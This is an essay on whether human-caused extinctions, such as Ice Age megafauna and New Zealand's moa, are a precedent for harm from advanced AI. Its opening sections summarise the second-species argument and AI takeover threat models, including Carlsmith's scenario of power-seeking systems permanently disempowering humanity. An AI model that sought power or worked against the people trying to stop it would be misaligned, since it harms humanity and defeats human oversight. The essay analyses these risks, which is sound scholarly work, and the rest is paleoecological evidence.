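# Human-caused extinctions of other species as a precedent for harm from advanced AI

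## The argument from extinct species and the two framings of AI risk

Humans have driven many other species extinct by hunting them, clearing the land they lived on, and carrying new predators and diseases into their habitats. People usually did this unintentionally, while seeking meat, hides, farmland or money. Writers on AI risk cite these extinctions as a precedent. They argue that if people wiped out weaker species without meaning to, AI systems more capable than people might do something similar to humanity.

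Biologists rarely witness the death of a species' last member, so they infer recent extinctions from failed searches and older ones from bones. The main register is the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which grades species from Least Concern to Extinct. *Three decades of classifying threatened species* (Akcakaya, 2026) reports that assessors had graded 172,620 species by 2025 and considered 48,646 of them threatened. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts at least 351 mammal species lost in the past 126,000 years, compared with roughly 5,700 alive today. Of the 351, 80 are known from historical reports since 1500, and the others only from fossils or remains at archaeological sites.

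Some of these animals died out in the Pleistocene, the age of repeated glaciations that ended 11,700 years ago, and the others in the Holocene, the warm period since then. Climate swung widely in the late Pleistocene but has been fairly steady since, so climate change is a less likely cause of the Holocene extinctions.

### The second-species argument

The usual name for the inference from extinct animals to endangered humans is the second-species argument. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a wiki page from a research group that studies the future of AI, gives it in three steps:

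1. Humans dominate other animals, to the point of driving some extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. So if a second "species" with better cognitive abilities arrives, control over what happens next will pass from people to it, and most of what could have made the future good will be lost.
3. AI will be such a "species", because it will overtake people in cognitive ability.

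The last two steps imply that humans will lose control to AI. The opening premise combines a historical claim with a causal one. The historical claim is that when people and animals want the same land, people tend to get it, which is a matter of record. The causal claim is that people get it because of their cognition, and establishing this requires some account of how each species died out, not just a list of extinct animals.

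Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the same worry the gorilla problem. He asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with machines far more intelligent than they are. Richard Ngo argues in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) that AI will surpass people at the tasks they use to control the world, so humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

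The conclusion in all these versions is about losing control, with extinction as the extreme case. Gorillas still exist, but their survival now depends largely on what people decide. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI, treating evidence that AI could cause severe disruption as weaker than evidence that it could end the human species or do some other permanent damage on that scale. An extinct bird and a gorilla in a reserve therefore support different predictions, and a writer who switches between them mid-argument is no longer defending the same claim. The analogy has other weak points. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight", chiefly because people can shape the AI they build, whereas chimpanzees had no control over human evolution.

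### The structural framing and the takeover framing

Researchers disagree about how advanced AI would harm humanity if the precedent holds, and they cite human-caused extinctions to support two quite different accounts.

The structural framing comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). At the time, most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person uses the technology to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step in a causal chain. They added a third perspective, structure, which covers the environment and incentives that push people towards risky choices. They gave the example of the European railway system before the First World War. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. On one prominent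 interpretation, this helped to start and widen the war, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also give a test for structural risk, which is that changing any one agent's behavior would leave the risk about the same. Risks from misuse or accidents, by contrast, would fall substantially if a particular agent, such as a criminal or a careless engineer, behaved better. They apply this thinking to a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim in time to brake, although commentators first blamed poor machine vision. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. A more careful engineer might have left the brake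 on, but the next engineer would have faced the same pressure.

Later definitions use the same test. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and that a change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has a similar category of "systemic" risks, threats that "no single actor intended". In its strongest form, the structural framing is the view that AI catastrophe would come from the incentives and interactions of many actors, none of whom intends or controls the outcome.

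In the takeover framing, catastrophe would come from AI systems that have their own goals and gain control over people. Carlsmith gives the most explicit version, in six steps. First, by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. Second, there are strong incentives to build them. Third, it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive enough to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems seek power, causing more than a trillion dollars in damage. Fifth, their combined efforts permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. Sixth, this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put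 the probability that all six steps hold at about 5 percent in 2021 and raised it above 10 percent a year later.

This chain depends on power being useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith contrasts the risk with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a capable system whose goals conflict with ours would work against the people trying to stop it.

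The two framings overlap. Carlsmith's second step is about incentives, and competition between developers could lead them to deploy a system that then takes over. Shah and colleagues say their risk areas are neither exclusive nor exhaustive. The framings differ in what would have prevented the disaster. An AI system with better goals would have been enough under the takeover framing, at least where a single system was responsible, but not under the structural framing, because the same pressures would have acted on everyone else.

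Neither framing requires malice toward humanity. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, argues that machines could take control by pursuing fixed objectives that people specified badly, without becoming conscious and inventing their own. On the structural side, Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a machine economy that covers farmland with solar panels. Kulveit and colleagues describe "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture.

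People bore most extinct animals no ill will, but this does not favor either framing, because both involve indifference, in the sense of giving a being's survival little or no weight. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) makes a similarly ambiguous comparison, likening humans facing highly capable AI to animals that cannot contend with human industrial expansion. Readers could see that expansion either as a more capable agent taking what it wants or as the work of thousands of farms, railways and firms that no one directed as a whole.

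### Three kinds of intent

The word "unintended" is often misused in discussions of extinction because it covers too much. People may intend to exterminate a species, as when a government pays a bounty on every wolf until none remain. They may intend to kill individual animals without any intention towards the species, as when a whaling crew kills whales for their oil. Or they may harm a species as a side effect of doing something else, as when a ship's crew lets rats ashore on an island and the rats eat the eggs of the birds there.

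Most species that people hunted to extinction are like the whales in that hunters killed each animal deliberately but did not intend to wipe out the species. A hunter who shoots one of the last hundred animals is doing the same thing, for the same purpose, as an earlier hunter who shot one of a million.

Conservation statistics do not separate these cases well, because they sort threats by activity. *A Standard Lexicon for Biodiversity Conservation* (Salafsky, Salzer and colleagues, 2008) sets out the standard scheme. Its heading for hunting land animals covers killing for food, trade, sport, research or culture, as well as pest control, persecution and even accidental deaths. All three kinds of intent fall under that one heading, while farming, building and introduced species have headings of their own. Readers therefore can't tell from a count of species under "hunting" how many of them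 anyone wanted to eliminate.

The figures suggest that side effects account for a large part of the damage. Doherty and colleagues, whose count *Open border ecosystems* quotes, implicate invasive predators in the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species, or 58 percent of contemporary extinctions in those groups. "Implicate" is a loose word, and hunting or forest clearing may have contributed to many of the same extinctions. For present-day threats, Salafsky, Relton and colleagues (2024), in *Classification of direct threats to the conservation of ecosystems and species 4.0*, examined 32,271 entries in which teams from 2,943 conservation projects recorded threats. Invasive plants and animals made up 8.6 percent of the entries, dams and water management 7.1 percent, and the hunting and collecting of land animals 3.7 percent. The entries include threats to ecosystems as well as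 species, so they indicate what conservationists are dealing with and only roughly what causes extinctions.

Writers on AI disagree about how to classify the middle case. Critch and Tsimerman call a catastrophe intentional if someone meant to kill only part of the population and nearly everyone died as a result. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a planned murder of one person that also kills many bystanders counts as mass murder. Applied to animals, their rule would classify the extinction of a species hunted for its meat as intentional. But such an extinction is also close to a textbook case of structural harm, because many hunters contributed to it and none aimed to cause it. Either label is defensible if the writer states what was intended.

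The same distinction applies to AI. A system that killed people one at a time for some further purpose would know that it was doing harm. Shah and colleagues would call this misalignment, which they define as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. A machine economy that slowly made the air unbreathable might contain no system that knew it was causing harm. Extinctions caused by hunting are more directly relevant to the first case, and those caused by clearing forests to the second.

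### Five questions for each extinction

Bare totals of lost species leave all this unsettled. The details of individual cases can do more, and five questions draw out the details that matter:

1. What killed the species? The candidates are hunting, habitat loss, introduced species (animals, plants or diseases that people carry to a place where they did not live before) and changes in climate, often in combination. If climate did most of the work, the case is no precedent for anything an AI might do.
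2. What were people trying to get? The answer separates extermination from hunting and hunting from side effects. It also shows how much the prize was worth to them, and so how little the animal's survival weighed against it.
3. Did they know what they were doing to it? Hunters can see that game is scarce in their own valley and still have no idea that there is none left anywhere else. People who knew and carried on make a much better model of an indifferent agent than people who had no means of knowing.
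4. How many independent actors took part, and would a single decision-maker have stopped? Numbers alone don't make a case structural. A thousand hunters may each lose by holding back while the others go on shooting, and in that situation one owner of the whole herd might have spared enough animals to breed. But if the owner would have preferred cattle on the same land, the species was doomed either way and competition explains little.
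5. What gave people the advantage? The second-species argument depends on the answer being cognition. It could also be culture built up over generations, which AI Impacts lists as a rival explanation, or sheer numbers, or the animals they brought with them. A rat on an island does not outwit the birds in any sense that resembles a superintelligent machine, although it took human ships to get it there.

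The fourth question bears most directly on the choice between the framings, but it is also the hardest to answer because it concerns something that did not happen. Researchers can reason from prices, laws and letters in well-documented cases, but for the Pleistocene they have only physical remains such as spear points and bones.

The answers also affect any numerical estimate of the danger. A base rate is the frequency of an event in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. Critch and Krueger give a simple example when they estimate the chance that a natural event will end humanity in the next century. No natural event has done so in the past 100 centuries. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for events with few or no recorded occurrences, gives the chance of an event on the next trial as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of trials so far and s is the number of times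 the event occurred. With s = 0 and n = 100, the result is 1/102, or about 1 percent, which they treat as an upper bound.

That calculation is easy because the reference class is hard to dispute, whereas choosing one is the main difficulty with extinct animals. Since 1500, 80 of roughly 5,780 mammal species have disappeared, or 1.4 percent. But extinctions are concentrated on islands, which make up 6.7 percent of the Earth's land and account for about 70 percent of documented extinctions since 1500, according to *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates*. Someone who compares humanity to a widespread and adaptable mammal will therefore start from a much lower estimate of extinction risk than someone who compares it to an island bird meeting its first predator.

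## The large mammals of the Americas, Australia and Eurasia

Extinction has been rare among continental mammals since 1500, but by then the continents had already lost most of their largest species. Mammoths, ground sloths, giant kangaroos and many other large animals died out over roughly the last 50,000 years, in what biologists call the late-Quaternary extinctions. These large animals are known as megafauna, a term that usually covers animals above about 45 kg, though some studies start at 10 kg.

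Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, review the evidence from every inhabited continent. They find that only 11 of 57 species of plant-eating land mammal weighing at least 1,000 kg survived to the year 1000: three elephants, four rhinoceroses, the hippopotamus, the giraffe and two relatives of cattle. In all, 134 known species of land mammal weighing 100 kg or more died out, as did many giant tortoises and flightless birds. Very few mammals between 1 and 9 kg disappeared, and plants and invertebrates lost hardly any species. No other extinction event of the past 66 million years was so strongly biased towards large animals.

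The timing and severity of the extinctions differed by region. In Australia and New Guinea, most occurred between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. In the Americas, they began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago and continued until perhaps 5,000 years ago. Eurasia lost species at different times in different regions across the whole period. Extinctions on islands generally came later, and New Zealand's moa disappeared only about 600 years ago. Australia lost every land species of 50 kg or more, and the Americas lost all their elephant relatives, ground sloths and native horses, but sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia kept most of their large mammals.

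### Why Africa and southern Asia lost fewer species

Africa and southern Asia also lost large mammals, but only a small proportion of them. Africa's losses included a species of elephant, a giant buffalo and a giant warthog, and southern Asia lost a species of elephant, a species of hippopotamus and a giant tapir. Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, found that no region of sub-Saharan Africa had lost more than 13 percent of its large mammal species, while Uruguay had lost 78 percent.

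The usual explanation is that large animals in Africa and southern Asia had a very long time to adjust as hunters slowly improved. Hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, evolved in Africa and spread early to southern Asia. Dominguez-Rodrigo, Baquedano and colleagues (2026) report in *Earliest evidence of elephant butchery at Olduvai Gorge (Tanzania)* that early humans were already cutting up elephants in East Africa. Large animals in Australia and the Americas had no such history with hominins when they met skilled hunters. The weakness of this explanation is that nobody knows how the African and Asian animals adjusted. Svenning and colleagues mention smaller bodies and faster breeding, because heavily hunted animals today change in both ways.

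Another possibility is that Africa's most vulnerable species had already gone. Sub-Saharan Africa lost its sabre-toothed cats in the Early Pleistocene, long before *Homo sapiens* existed, and it was also losing species of very large herbivores. Giant tortoises, which are easy to catch, vanished first from Africa, then from mainland Eurasia, then from Australia and the Americas, and last from islands. If early hominins caused those losses, Africa's extinctions came sooner and more gradually, and the 13 percent understates the damage. But other researchers attribute the early African losses to climate. Parasites and diseases that had evolved alongside hominins may also have kept human numbers down where hominins had lived longest.

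### The evidence that people were responsible

Sandom and colleagues compared human and climatic explanations worldwide. They listed 177 mammal species of at least 10 kg that had disappeared, either globally or from a continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. They divided the world, excluding islands, into 229 regions, calculated the share of large mammals each had lost, and tested how well human and climatic data predicted that share.

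For climate, the researchers measured how much temperature and rainfall had changed between the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, and the present, and how fast animals would have had to move to stay in the same conditions. For human history, they sorted the regions into sub-Saharan Africa, where hominins originated; regions where archaic humans such as the Neanderthals had lived before *Homo sapiens* arrived; and regions where *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin.

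Human history alone accounted for 64 percent of the variation in losses, and the best climate model for 20 percent. Climate had a detectable effect only in Eurasia. Southern South America had some of the worst losses anywhere and sub-Saharan Africa the mildest, although the two regions went through similar changes in climate. California lost 21 species, 53 percent of its large mammals, although its climate and vegetation changed relatively little.

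These results also show that losses in the Americas and Australia were not greatest where the climate changed most. This counts against the popular compromise that climate change weakened the animals and hunters then drove them to extinction.

The comparison's 229 regions provide far fewer than 229 independent tests, because people settled Australia and the Americas only a few times. Sandom and colleagues corrected for the similarity of neighbouring regions, but no correction can rule out that some other feature those continents shared, such as slower or more easily caught animals, caused the extinctions. Not all the later studies are independent either, because Svenning co-authored both the 2014 analysis and *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023), which used the genomes of 139 surviving species to estimate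 their past numbers. More than 90 percent of those species had declined severely, starting between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and the declines followed the spread of people rather than changes in climate.

Australia provides a separate check because its megafauna disappeared long before the end of the last ice age. In *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*, Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues (2016) began with 2,138 dated fossils and kept the 659 with the most reliable ages, which covered 16 genera (groups of closely related species). The youngest known fossil of a genus is almost certainly older than its last living member, so they used six statistical methods to estimate when each genus died out. The extinctions peaked about 42,100 years ago. The same methods put the first people in Australia at 55,600 years ago, so people and megafauna shared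 the continent for about 13,500 years.

Saltré and colleagues then compared the number of genera lost in each 2,000-year interval with six records of past climate. For each record, they calculated a ratio measuring how much better a model with a climate effect fitted the data than a model without one. A ratio well above 3 would have been strong evidence for climate, but none exceeded 1.2, even when they allowed for delayed effects. Australia had also had hotter and drier periods between 123,000 and 72,000 years ago, and all 16 genera survived them.

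van der Kaars, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Humans rather than climate the primary cause of Pleistocene megafaunal extinction*, approached the question without using bones. They analysed a core of sediment from the seabed about 100 km off south-western Australia, which holds pollen, charcoal and fungal spores that wind and rivers carried from the land over 150,000 years. One of the fungi, *Sporormiella*, grows on the dung of plant-eating animals, so its spores give a rough measure of how many large herbivores lived nearby. The spores remained abundant through wet periods and very dry ones. Then, between 45,000 and 43,100 years ago, they fell from 9.7 percent of the pollen count to 2 percent, and they never recovered. The vegetation had turned from woodland to open scrub about 70,000 years ago, some 25,000 years before the animals collapsed.

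The two Australian studies differ on timing. Van der Kaars and colleagues take people to have spread across the continent by 47,000 years ago, which puts the extinctions within 4,000 years of their arrival. Other archaeologists place the first landing as early as 65,000 years ago. An early landing in the north and a slow spread south could reconcile the dates, but a long overlap between people and the animals fits gradual attrition much better than rapid slaughter.

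Australia lacks direct evidence that people killed these animals. For decades the best candidate was an extinct short-faced kangaroo's shin bone, found in Mammoth Cave in Western Australia, with a deep cut in it. Michael Archer and two colleagues proposed in 1980 that people had made the cut, probably while butchering the animal. Archer, Akerman and colleagues (2025), in *Australia's First Peoples*, re-examined the bone with a high-resolution scanner and reversed that conclusion. The bone has at least nine long cracks, which opened as it dried out. Inside the cut they found a short crosswise crack that ends where it meets two of the long ones, so it must have formed after them. The blow that made the cut probably also caused this crosswise crack, so somebody struck the bone after it had dried, and more likely after it had fossilized, perhaps to pull it out of the cave deposit.

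Archer and colleagues also dispute three other possible signs of hunting or butchery. The marks on a tooth of *Diprotodon*, a giant relative of the wombat, probably came from a small marsupial predator. A set of burnt eggshells may belong to a smaller bird than the extinct giant *Genyornis*. A *Diprotodon* bone found in a rock shelter has no tool marks. They conclude that no hard evidence of either hunting or butchery remains, though hunting may still have happened. Their findings remove part of the support cited by van der Kaars and colleagues, who relied on the eggshells and the rock shelter as signs of contact. The dates of the extinctions, and their lack of any relationship to climate, do not depend on those specimens.

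### The case for climate in North America

Researchers have argued longest about the extinctions in North America. Paul Martin, who developed the modern overkill hypothesis from the 1960s onwards, argued that hunters killed large animals faster than the animals could breed. He blamed the Clovis people, who made grooved spear points about 13,000 years ago and who he thought were the first people on the continent south of the ice.

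Grayson and Meltzer (2003), in *A requiem for North American overkill*, gave the fullest reply. North America lost some 35 genera, mostly of large mammals, but they found good evidence that Clovis people had hunted only two of them, mammoths at 12 sites and mastodons at two. Fossil horses are more common than either, and camels nearly as common as mastodons, yet no site showed that people had killed a horse or a camel. Martin answered that the animals disappeared too quickly to leave many such sites. Grayson and Meltzer objected that hypotheses rarely predict a lack of supporting evidence.

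They also objected that only 15 of the 35 genera are known to have survived past 12,000 radiocarbon years ago (roughly 14,000 calendar years), so the others may have died out before Clovis people appeared. And although people undoubtedly wiped out animals on many islands, they argued, island populations are small and, unlike continental ones, cannot draw replacements from elsewhere.

Some of this case has weakened since 2003. Svenning and colleagues cite kill sites for many more species, including ground sloths, horses, bears and relatives of the camel in South America. The University of Utah's research summary *Pleistocene Megafaunal Extinctions in North America* describes Wolfe and Broughton's direct answer to the point about missing horses. They compared how often each animal appears at archaeological sites with how often it appears as a fossil, and found that the two rise together, as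 they should if hunters killed whatever large animal they met. *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points* connects the losses in South America to growing human numbers and a new kind of stone spear point.

The objection about dates is also weaker than it looks. In *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, Surovell (2026) simulated an extinction in which people and their prey coexisted for more than 500 years, and drew 30 random dates from the remains of each. In more than half of the trials, the latest animal date was older than the earliest human date, which would wrongly suggest that the prey died out before people arrived. This could explain why the last known fossils of some genera are slightly too old, but not why the Aztlan rabbit's latest remains predate Clovis by at least 7,000 years.

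Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, made the strongest statistical case for climate. They used 521 radiocarbon dates from large animals and 938 from archaeological sites, assuming that more dated remains from a period mean a larger population. Because each date is uncertain by decades or centuries, they generated many possible sequences of events consistent with the dates, fitted a regression to each, and combined the results. Between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago, animal numbers fell as the climate cooled but showed no relationship with human numbers. Stewart and colleagues suspect that the decline was caused by the Younger Dryas, a sharp return to cold conditions that began about 12,900 years ago and rapidly changed the vegetation.

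Their finding is evidence against growing numbers of hunters as the main cause, but they do not rule out a human role. A few hunters might have removed a species that many others depended on, or broken large populations into groups too small to survive.

Pelton, Mackie and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate population proxies do not exist between 11.7 and 15 ka*, objected that neither set of dates could support the analysis. They estimated that 25.8 percent of the supposedly human dates from the main study period did not come from archaeological deposits. These dates were most common in the earliest centuries, where they made people seem to be present too early. Clear evidence of people hunting the extinct species covers only about 700 of the period's 3,300 years. The bone dates are unreliable because older bones are more likely to have rotted away. Bones become scarcer further back in time,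 and the climate becomes colder towards the height of the ice age, so the two will appear related whether or not cold killed any animals. Pelton and colleagues, who include Surovell, still trust the bone dates to show a decline when the number of bones falls towards the present, because decay cannot make recent bones scarcer than older ones. That fall begins about 13,000 years ago, when signs of people become widespread.

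The causes may also have been mixed. *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (Broughton and Weitzel, 2018) looked at particular animals in particular regions and found that three cases fitted hunting, five fitted climate and one fitted both. Stewart and colleagues reused the data that Broughton and Weitzel had assembled. For the Arctic, Mann et al. (2015) argue that large animals had always survived by moving long distances as their pastures shifted, until spreading peat bogs and rising seas permanently blocked their routes.

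Supporters of the overkill hypothesis ask why animals that had survived many earlier swings between cold and warm should have died out during the last one. Meltzer replies in *Overkill, glacial history, and the extinction of North America's Ice Age megafauna* (2020) that this argument is sound only if earlier swings were like the last one and the same animals lived through them unchanged. In Meltzer's view, nobody has demonstrated either. Svenning and colleagues answer the first point with evidence that several earlier glaciations had larger ice sheets or more severe cooling, and that abrupt climate changes had been common for at least 1.5 million years. Elephants and their relatives had lived in North America continuously for 16 million years.

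Even a very unusual end to the last ice age would not explain the extinctions in Australia, which peaked some 30,000 years earlier, or the many losses in the tropics. People are therefore the most probable main cause of the worldwide pattern, though climate may have contributed substantially to individual losses in North America and northern Eurasia. *Warming, thresholds and extinctions*, a review from August 2026, still describes the roles of climate and people as debated.

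### Hunting, fire and habitat

If people caused the extinctions, they could have done so by burning the vegetation that the animals ate rather than by hunting them for food. The extinctions would then have been a side effect of managing land.

The evidence for burning is patchy. O'Keefe and colleagues (cited by Surovell) linked the disappearance of large mammals from the Rancho La Brea tar pits in California to a fire-driven change in the ecosystem. In south-western Australia, van der Kaars and colleagues found no lasting change in charcoal when people arrived. Sandom and colleagues describe a study in which large animals in north-eastern Australia declined before the vegetation changed. The loss of grazing animals may have caused that change, and probably fiercer fires too, because uneaten plants became fuel. Grayson and Meltzer knew of no evidence that Clovis people had disrupted their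 environment as settlers did on islands.

The best reason to favour hunting as the explanation is that mostly large animals died out. Fire, dogs and new diseases would have harmed small animals too, so Svenning and colleagues reject all three as general explanations. Large animals are especially vulnerable to hunting because they breed slowly. Some species probably died out because they lost the large mammals they depended on, including scavenging birds, dung beetles and perhaps big predators.

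### How a modest catch can end a species

Surovell's simulation shows how few hunters it takes. It follows one prey species, modelled on a North American camel of about 700 kg, and one human population. With *H* for the number of people and *A* for the number of animals, the rules for each year are:

- People next year = *H* + 0.01 × *H* × (1 − *H*/10,000)
- Animals next year = *A* + 0.14 × *A* × (1 − *A*/100,000) − 0.75 × *H*

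The land can support 100,000 prey animals and 10,000 people. The prey population's maximum growth rate, reached when it is small and well fed, is 0.14 a year. The human population starts at 100 and grows by at most 1 percent a year. Each person kills 0.75 animals a year.

A herd at full capacity has no surplus, since births only replace deaths. A very small herd has little surplus because it has few mothers. The surplus is greatest halfway between, at 50,000 animals, where it comes to 0.14 × 50,000 × 0.5, or 3,500 a year. (The general formula is the growth rate times the capacity, divided by four.) Dividing 3,500 by 0.75 gives about 4,670 people. Once the human population passes that number, it kills more animals each year than a herd of any size can replace, and only a smaller catch could save the species. Running the two rules year by year gives approximately these values:

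| Year | People | Animals killed that year | Share of the herd left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 270 | 200 | 99% |
| 300 | 1,670 | 1,250 | 91% |
| 400 | 3,500 | 2,600 | 78% |
| 447 | 4,670 | 3,500 | 65% |
| 480 | 5,500 | 4,100 | 50% |
| 514 | 6,300 | 4,700 | 0% |

The herd shrinks by half over 480 years, then dies out in another 34. Nearly two-thirds of the animals are still alive when the people cross the fatal threshold, around year 447.

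The number of people needed to overhunt the prey falls in direct proportion to the prey's growth rate. If the prey grew at 7 percent a year instead of 14, the largest surplus would be 1,750 animals, and hunting by about 2,330 people would exceed it. The human population would reach that size around year 340, more than a century earlier than it would reach the threshold for 14 percent growth. Van der Kaars and colleagues cite a more extreme estimate, that killing one young animal per person per decade could wipe out a slow-breeding species within a few hundred years.

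The other mechanism is diet switching. When a predator that lives on one kind of prey runs short of it, the predator's numbers fall and the prey can recover. The people Surovell describes switch to other food, so their population keeps growing as the herd collapses, and they still kill the camels they meet.

Surovell built the simulation to study how well archaeologists could date overkill. It assumes that overkill happened, so it is not evidence that it did. In a further 10,000 runs with random values for growth, capacity and hunting, the prey died out in 99.1 percent. That figure depends partly on the rule that each person keeps killing 0.75 animals a year however rare the animals become, although real hunters would take longer to find each one. If the catch instead fell in proportion to the herd, so that hunters who took 0.75 animals each from a herd at full capacity took half as many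 from one at half capacity, 10,000 people would kill 7.5 percent of the herd each year. A species that can grow by 14 percent a year would then settle at about 46 percent of its capacity and survive, but one that could grow by only 7 percent would still die out. Slow breeding is therefore the more dependable of the two mechanisms, and diet switching wipes out faster breeders only if people keep seeking them out when they are rare.

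Surovell also leaves out geography. Real animals could survive for a time in places people had not reached, which may be why the giant deer of Eurasia persisted for more than 5,000 years after its remains were most common. Surovell allows that the deer's extinction may have had nothing to do with people.

### What the hunters wanted and what they could have known

People killed these animals mainly for food, and nothing suggests that anyone wanted to wipe out a species. The meat was valuable but replaceable, since the hunters' descendants lived without it.

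Whether anyone could have noticed the decline depends on its speed. In the simulation, the herd loses about 9 percent of its animals in the first 300 years, too slowly for anyone to notice. The last half of the herd disappears within a single adult lifetime, so an old hunter would have remembered when there were more animals. The decline in Australia may have been much slower. If the dung spores tracked the number of animals, and that number fell steadily over the 1,900 years, each 25-year generation would have seen a drop of about 2 percent. But the samples from the core are about 700 years apart, so a sudden crash within that period would look the same.

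Hunters who noticed that game was scarce could have seen only their own part of a continent, and they had no way to learn that the animals were equally scarce everywhere else. Every earlier generation that ran short could have moved on and found more. It was only at the end of the 18th century that European scholars began to recognise that mammoths and ground sloths had existed and died out. The hunters are therefore a poor model of an agent that understands the harm it does and continues anyway.

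Many independent groups took part in the hunting. If Surovell's 10,000 people lived in bands of 25, there would be 400 bands, and one band that gave up hunting camels would spare about 19 animals out of 7,500 a year. No single band could have saved the species, which is what Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk requires. A single ruler with good information could have saved it with little sacrifice by limiting each person to slightly under 0.35 animals a year, or about one every three years, before the herd fell too far. But a ruler who knew only what the hunters knew would have had no reason to set a limit, so ignorance explains more of the outcome than competition does.

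It is less clear what gave humans their advantage. Projectiles, traps and fire let people kill adult animals that had probably had no predators before, and making them takes intelligence. Yet archaic humans also hunted large animals capably, and they caused no losses on this scale. Svenning and colleagues attribute the difference to the denser populations and changing culture of *Homo sapiens*, which supports the rival explanation that AI Impacts lists. It also mattered that the prey bred slowly and that people could live on other food. In sub-Saharan Africa, people with the same cognitive abilities lived beside elephants, rhinoceroses and hippopotamuses for tens of thousands of years without wiping them out, so a gap in cognitive ability is not enough to predict which species will survive.

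## New Zealand's moa and the birds of the Pacific islands

Moa were wingless, plant-eating birds that lived only in New Zealand. There were nine species, and the heaviest females weighed about 250 kg. Polynesian settlers, the ancestors of the Māori, reached New Zealand in the 13th century, and within about 200 years all moa were extinct. The climate was fairly stable at the time, so there is little of the debate over human and climatic causes that surrounds the extinction of the Ice Age mammals. The extinction is also recent enough for researchers to date it much more precisely than any on the continents.

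### Dating the settlers and the last moa

In *A high-precision chronology for the rapid extinction of New Zealand moa*, Perry, Wheeler and colleagues (2014) collected 653 radiocarbon dates on moa remains and rejected most of them. They kept only dates from modern methods and reliable materials, with a measurement error below 10 percent of the age. After they also excluded birds that died long before people arrived, 111 dates remained. None of the dates that had seemed to show moa alive after 1500 passed these tests. One came from a bone at Tumbledown Bay that the researchers could not find again. They dated two other fragments from the site, and both were far too old to support late survival.

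Like Saltré and colleagues in Australia, Perry and colleagues estimated the extinction date statistically, from the spacing of the latest dates. They dated people's arrival using rat droppings and rat-gnawed seeds. Pacific rats could reach New Zealand only in people's boats, so people must have landed by the date of the oldest droppings and seeds.

Their two preferred methods date the arrival of people to about 1231 and 1235 and the extinction of the moa to about 1440 and 1445. The interval of roughly 210 years, with a range of 141 to 346, is probably an overestimate, because two gnawed seeds with large dating errors make the arrival date several decades earlier. If people arrived in about 1280, as many archaeologists think, the moa survived for only about 160 years afterward.

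Only four of the 111 dates come from the North Island, so the chronology mainly describes the South Island. *Reconstructing colonization dynamics to establish how human activities transformed island biodiversity* projects that people spread faster across the North Island, which makes it unlikely that moa survived much later there.

Perry and colleagues also dated the loss of moa at two South Island sites about 550 km apart: Wairau Bar, an early Māori settlement, and Daley's Flat, a natural deposit of bones and droppings in the Dart River valley. Moa vanished from both at nearly the same time, 30 to 50 years before they went extinct. Hunters seem to have killed off the moa in accessible areas first, leaving a few birds in remote places for some decades. Remains in the later layers of archaeological sites suggest that people were butchering moa far from where they ate them, so they evidently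 kept travelling to find moa after the birds had become scarce nearby.

### Whether the moa were already declining

An earlier genetic study had suggested that moa populations collapsed before people arrived, perhaps because of volcanic eruptions or disease. Allentoft, Heller and colleagues tested this in *Extinct New Zealand megafauna were not in decline before human colonization* (2014), using DNA from 281 moa of four species. The bones came from five deposits within a 10 km radius on the South Island, and most were from the 4,000 years before the extinction.

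A shrinking population loses genetic variants by chance, so a long decline should have left later birds less genetically varied than earlier ones. Allentoft and colleagues found no such loss in any of the four moa species. For the largest, *Dinornis robustus*, they also simulated possible population histories and compared the results with the real DNA. A growing population fitted about five times better than a shrinking one, though a constant population remained possible. They estimated that about 25,000 *D. robustus* were alive when people arrived.

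The data were too weak to reconstruct population size over time for the other three species, and all the birds came from one district. Even so, four species that lived alongside each other showed no sign of decline over several thousand years. The extinction left no genetic trace, probably because it happened too quickly.

### How few people it took

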